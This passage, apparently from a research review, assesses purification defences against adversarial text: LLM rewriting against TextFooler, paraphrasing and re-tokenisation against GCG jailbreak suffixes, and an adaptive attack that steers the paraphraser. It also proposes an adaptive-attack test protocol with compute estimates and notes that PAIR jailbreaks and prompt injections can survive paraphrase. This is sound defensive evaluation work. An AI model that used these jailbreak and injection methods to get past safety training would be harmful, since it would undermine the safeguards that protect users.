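A language model can rewrite the whole text without being told which words to replace. *Adversarial Text Purification* (Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite texts that TextFooler had altered, then gave the new versions to the classifier. On AG's News, this raised BERT's accuracy on the altered texts from 19.4% to 81.3% when TextFooler could choose from 50 synonyms per word.

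However, the prompt for this result contains both the wrong label and the correct one, and asks for a sentence that the classifier will label correctly. A defender who knew the correct label would not need a classifier. Moraffah and colleagues tried two simpler prompts:

| Instruction to GPT-3.5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite so that the text gets the given correct label | 81.3% |
| As above, without the instruction to correct the label | 78% |
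| Paraphrase the text | 52.7% |

They interpret the second row as the case where the correct label is unknown, but the only change they describe is removing an instruction, so the label may still have been in the prompt. The paraphrase is the only version that a defender could clearly use. It recovers less than half of the lost accuracy, even though the attack was static, with TextFooler's texts optimised against the bare classifier without the rewriter.

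The paper's examples suggest why paraphrasing falls short. In a news item about a police force, TextFooler changed "fraud squad chief" to "deception battalion massa", and the paraphrase kept that phrase. The classifier still labelled the item correctly, probably because other parts of the sentence had changed. Another item attributes a fall in consumer prices to a reversal of high energy costs, but one paraphrase attributes it to an increase in energy costs. The label is right, but a system that also had to answer questions about the item would now give the wrong cause.

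The reruns in *DiffuseDef* include ATINTER, a rewriter built from the smaller language model T5. It kept 68.0% accuracy under TextFooler on AG's News but only 25.0% on IMDB.

### Paraphrasing and re-tokenising prompts

Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt in at most 100 tokens before passing it to a chat model. They tested this defence with GCG suffixes optimised on undefended models, so the attack was static too. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

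| Model | No suffix | GCG suffix | GCG suffix, then paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca | 95% | 96% | 88% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco, because ChatGPT usually restated the request and dropped the gibberish. Paraphrasing can't make a model refuse requests it would answer even without the suffix (see the Alpaca row). The small drop for Alpaca came from ChatGPT sometimes declining to paraphrase a harmful request, so the attacker also has to get past the paraphraser's safety training.

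The defence also lowers the quality of ordinary answers. On AlpacaEval, performance fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. One reason is that ChatGPT sometimes answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues suspect that performance would fall more on prompts containing worked examples. They suggest paraphrasing only flagged prompts, which would limit the loss.

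Jain and colleagues then considered an attacker who knows the paraphraser's weights. The attacker first finds a string that jailbreaks the target model, then optimises a second string that makes the paraphraser output the first one. With Llama-2-7B-Chat as the paraphraser, GCG found an input that made it reproduce all ten tokens of an adversarial string. This is a single example, and they gave no success rate for the complete attack, but it shows that an attacker can steer the purifier, which is also a neural network. They expected the attack to be much harder without access to the paraphraser.

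The attacker does not need the paraphraser to copy text exactly. A paraphraser that samples its wording and copies each token with 95% probability reproduces ten tokens exactly only about 60% of the time. An attacker who optimised the input for the model's final answer, through the paraphraser, could accept any wording that jailbreaks the model, and would face an easier problem than the two-stage attack does.

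Re-tokenisation is milder because it leaves the text unchanged. A tokeniser normally builds tokens by merging characters into longer pieces. The defence skips a random share of these merges, so "studying" may reach the model as "study" and "ing". Suffixes that depend on an exact token sequence should then stop working. The figures below are attack success rates with 40% of the merges skipped, the best setting for Vicuna and Guanaco.

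| Model | Suffix, no defence | Suffix, re-tokenised | No suffix, no defence | No suffix, re-tokenised | Adapted suffix, re-tokenised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% | 11% |
| Guanaco | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% | 50% |
| Falcon | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% | 81% |

When the input was broken into smaller tokens, about half of the attacks still worked on Vicuna and Guanaco, and the defence did not help Falcon. It also made Vicuna slightly more willing to answer harmful requests that had no attack suffix. Jain and colleagues suspect that these models learned to refuse normally tokenised requests and are less reliable at recognising broken-up ones. The defence also lowered win rates on AlpacaEval, from 54.4% to 47.6% for Vicuna and from 53.2% to 48.9% for Guanaco.

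The adapted suffix consisted of single characters separated by spaces, which the defence cannot split further. It did no better than the original suffix on Vicuna or Guanaco, but it had succeeded only 7% of the time on Vicuna without any defence. The restriction to single characters apparently made the attack too weak to test the defence. Jain and colleagues also optimised the suffix with ordinary tokenisation, so the optimisation did not account for the random splits.

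### What a fair test would require

Researchers have tested most of these purifiers only against attacks written for undefended models. In their survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (June 2026), Alotaibi and Ahmed report that no published adaptive attack based on diffusion has broken Text Adversarial Purification, MaskPure or DiffuseDef, the three text-classifier purifiers they cover. They contrast this with the attacks on DiffPure, which followed the gradient through the whole purifier.

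The survey's search terms centred on diffusion, so it could have missed other kinds of attack, such as the adapted PWWS search against RMLM. It also describes the text version of the DiffPure attacks as straightforward, which holds better for DiffuseDef than for the others. DiffuseDef's noise and denoising steps are continuous, so a gradient can pass through them, although the attacker must still choose whole words at the end. Text Adversarial Purification and MaskPure fill the gaps with discrete words, so an attacker would have to approximate that step or search without gradients.

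A search without gradients can handle all of these defences in the same way, by treating the purifier and the classifier as one random function:

F(x) = E_r[f(T_r(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ_j f(T_{r_j}(x)).

T_r is the purifier with random choices r, and f is the classifier's score for the correct label. A fair test could run as follows:

1. Run the complete defended system on every candidate text and average the scores over n draws. Use the same draws for all candidates in a step.
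2. Use the classifier's scores before any vote.
3. Keep editing after the first wrong label until the average score is well past the decision boundary. The permitted changes must stay within the same limits on meaning as before.
4. Run the final text on fresh draws and report how often it fools the defence in a single submission.
5. Also try the texts from the static attack.
6. Report the number of model calls, and repeat the test with a larger budget. If accuracy is still falling, the figure is not yet a good estimate of robustness.

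For MaskPure, averaging 20 runs per swap would probably be enough for an attack to rank swaps reliably. If confidence varies between copies with a standard deviation of 0.35, and one swap lowers the average by 0.1 more than another, a search that uses a single run of 11 copies prefers the less effective swap about 25% of the time. Averaging 20 runs reduces this to below 1%.

The estimates below give the total computation for one AG's News item, counted in BERT runs. They assume that the search tries 877 candidates, the number of queries TextFooler made against DiffuseDef. One MaskPure run takes 22 runs of a BERT-sized model, because each of the 11 copies needs one run to fill the gaps and one to classify the result. One DiffuseDef query takes one BERT run plus 50 runs of a one-layer network, or about five BERT runs, since BERT has 12 layers.

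| Defence | BERT runs per query | Per candidate, 20 draws | Per news item |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMLM | 3 | 60 | about 53,000 |
| DiffuseDef | about 5 | about 84 | about 74,000 |
| MaskPure | 22 | 440 | about 386,000 |

DiffuseDef's figure grows less than twentyfold because the defence adds noise after BERT, so the attacker, like the defender, computes the hidden state once and reuses it for every draw.

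Even the MaskPure figure is only about one and a half times the number of checks that GCG makes for one suffix, and BERT is far smaller than a chat model. If one graphics card processes 2,000 short texts a second, the attack takes a little over three minutes per item, or about two days for 1,000 items. An attacker could avoid much of this computation by scoring every candidate once and averaging over repeated runs only for the most promising ones. On the same assumptions, an IMDB review would need about 1.4 million runs, each on a longer text. A research group could run these tests, so the computation required does not explain why they are missing.

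### Attacks carried by meaning

Rewriting by a strong language model might differ in kind from image purification. An image purifier has to return nearly the same picture, and that closeness is what makes BPDA work. A paraphraser can discard every word and keep only the meaning. Let R_x be the distribution of rewritten versions of a text x. Since the classifier sees only the rewritten text, and its score f lies between 0 and 1,

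|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ TV(R_x, R_x′),

where TV is the total variation distance. If the rewriter kept nothing but meaning, two texts with the same meaning would give the same distribution, and the right-hand side would be zero. No meaning-preserving word swap could then change the answer, however clever the search. This is the same argument as for random masking, except that the defender can't calculate the distance for a language model.

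Real rewriters fall short of this ideal. A paraphrase that still contains "deception battalion massa" would almost never come from the original news item, so the two distributions can have almost no overlap. An evaluator could check this by paraphrasing the original and altered texts many times and counting how often the planted words appear. Models stronger than GPT-3.5 would probably keep fewer of them, but even a strong model can misread an ambiguous word such as "laughable".

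Even an ideal rewriter would leave chat models open to many attacks, because the attacker does not have to preserve any particular meaning. PAIR's jailbreaks are fluent arguments or stories, which remain persuasive when paraphrased well. The successful prompt injections that presented the attacker's action as a routine step would probably survive too, since an accurate paraphrase has to mention the step. To stop these attacks, the paraphraser would have to judge which parts of the text are legitimate, which detectors already struggle to do.

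The paraphraser may also follow instructions in the attacker's text. ChatGPT sometimes answered prompts that it should have paraphrased, so it did not always separate the text from its own instructions. An attacker may therefore be able to influence the paraphrase without GCG or the model's weights. A search that proposes natural wordings, observes each paraphrase and the final answer, and averages over several paraphrases would test this directly. With 800 proposals and ten paraphrases of each, it would need 8,000 paraphrases and 8,000 answers per request.

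Paraphrasing can still help against attackers who only replay known suffixes, as the Vicuna result shows. It also forces an optimised attack to work through the prompt's meaning, which rules out many strings that would jailbreak the undefended model. The remaining protection depends on how many prompts can jailbreak the target model through their meaning alone, which is determined more by the model's training than by the purifier.
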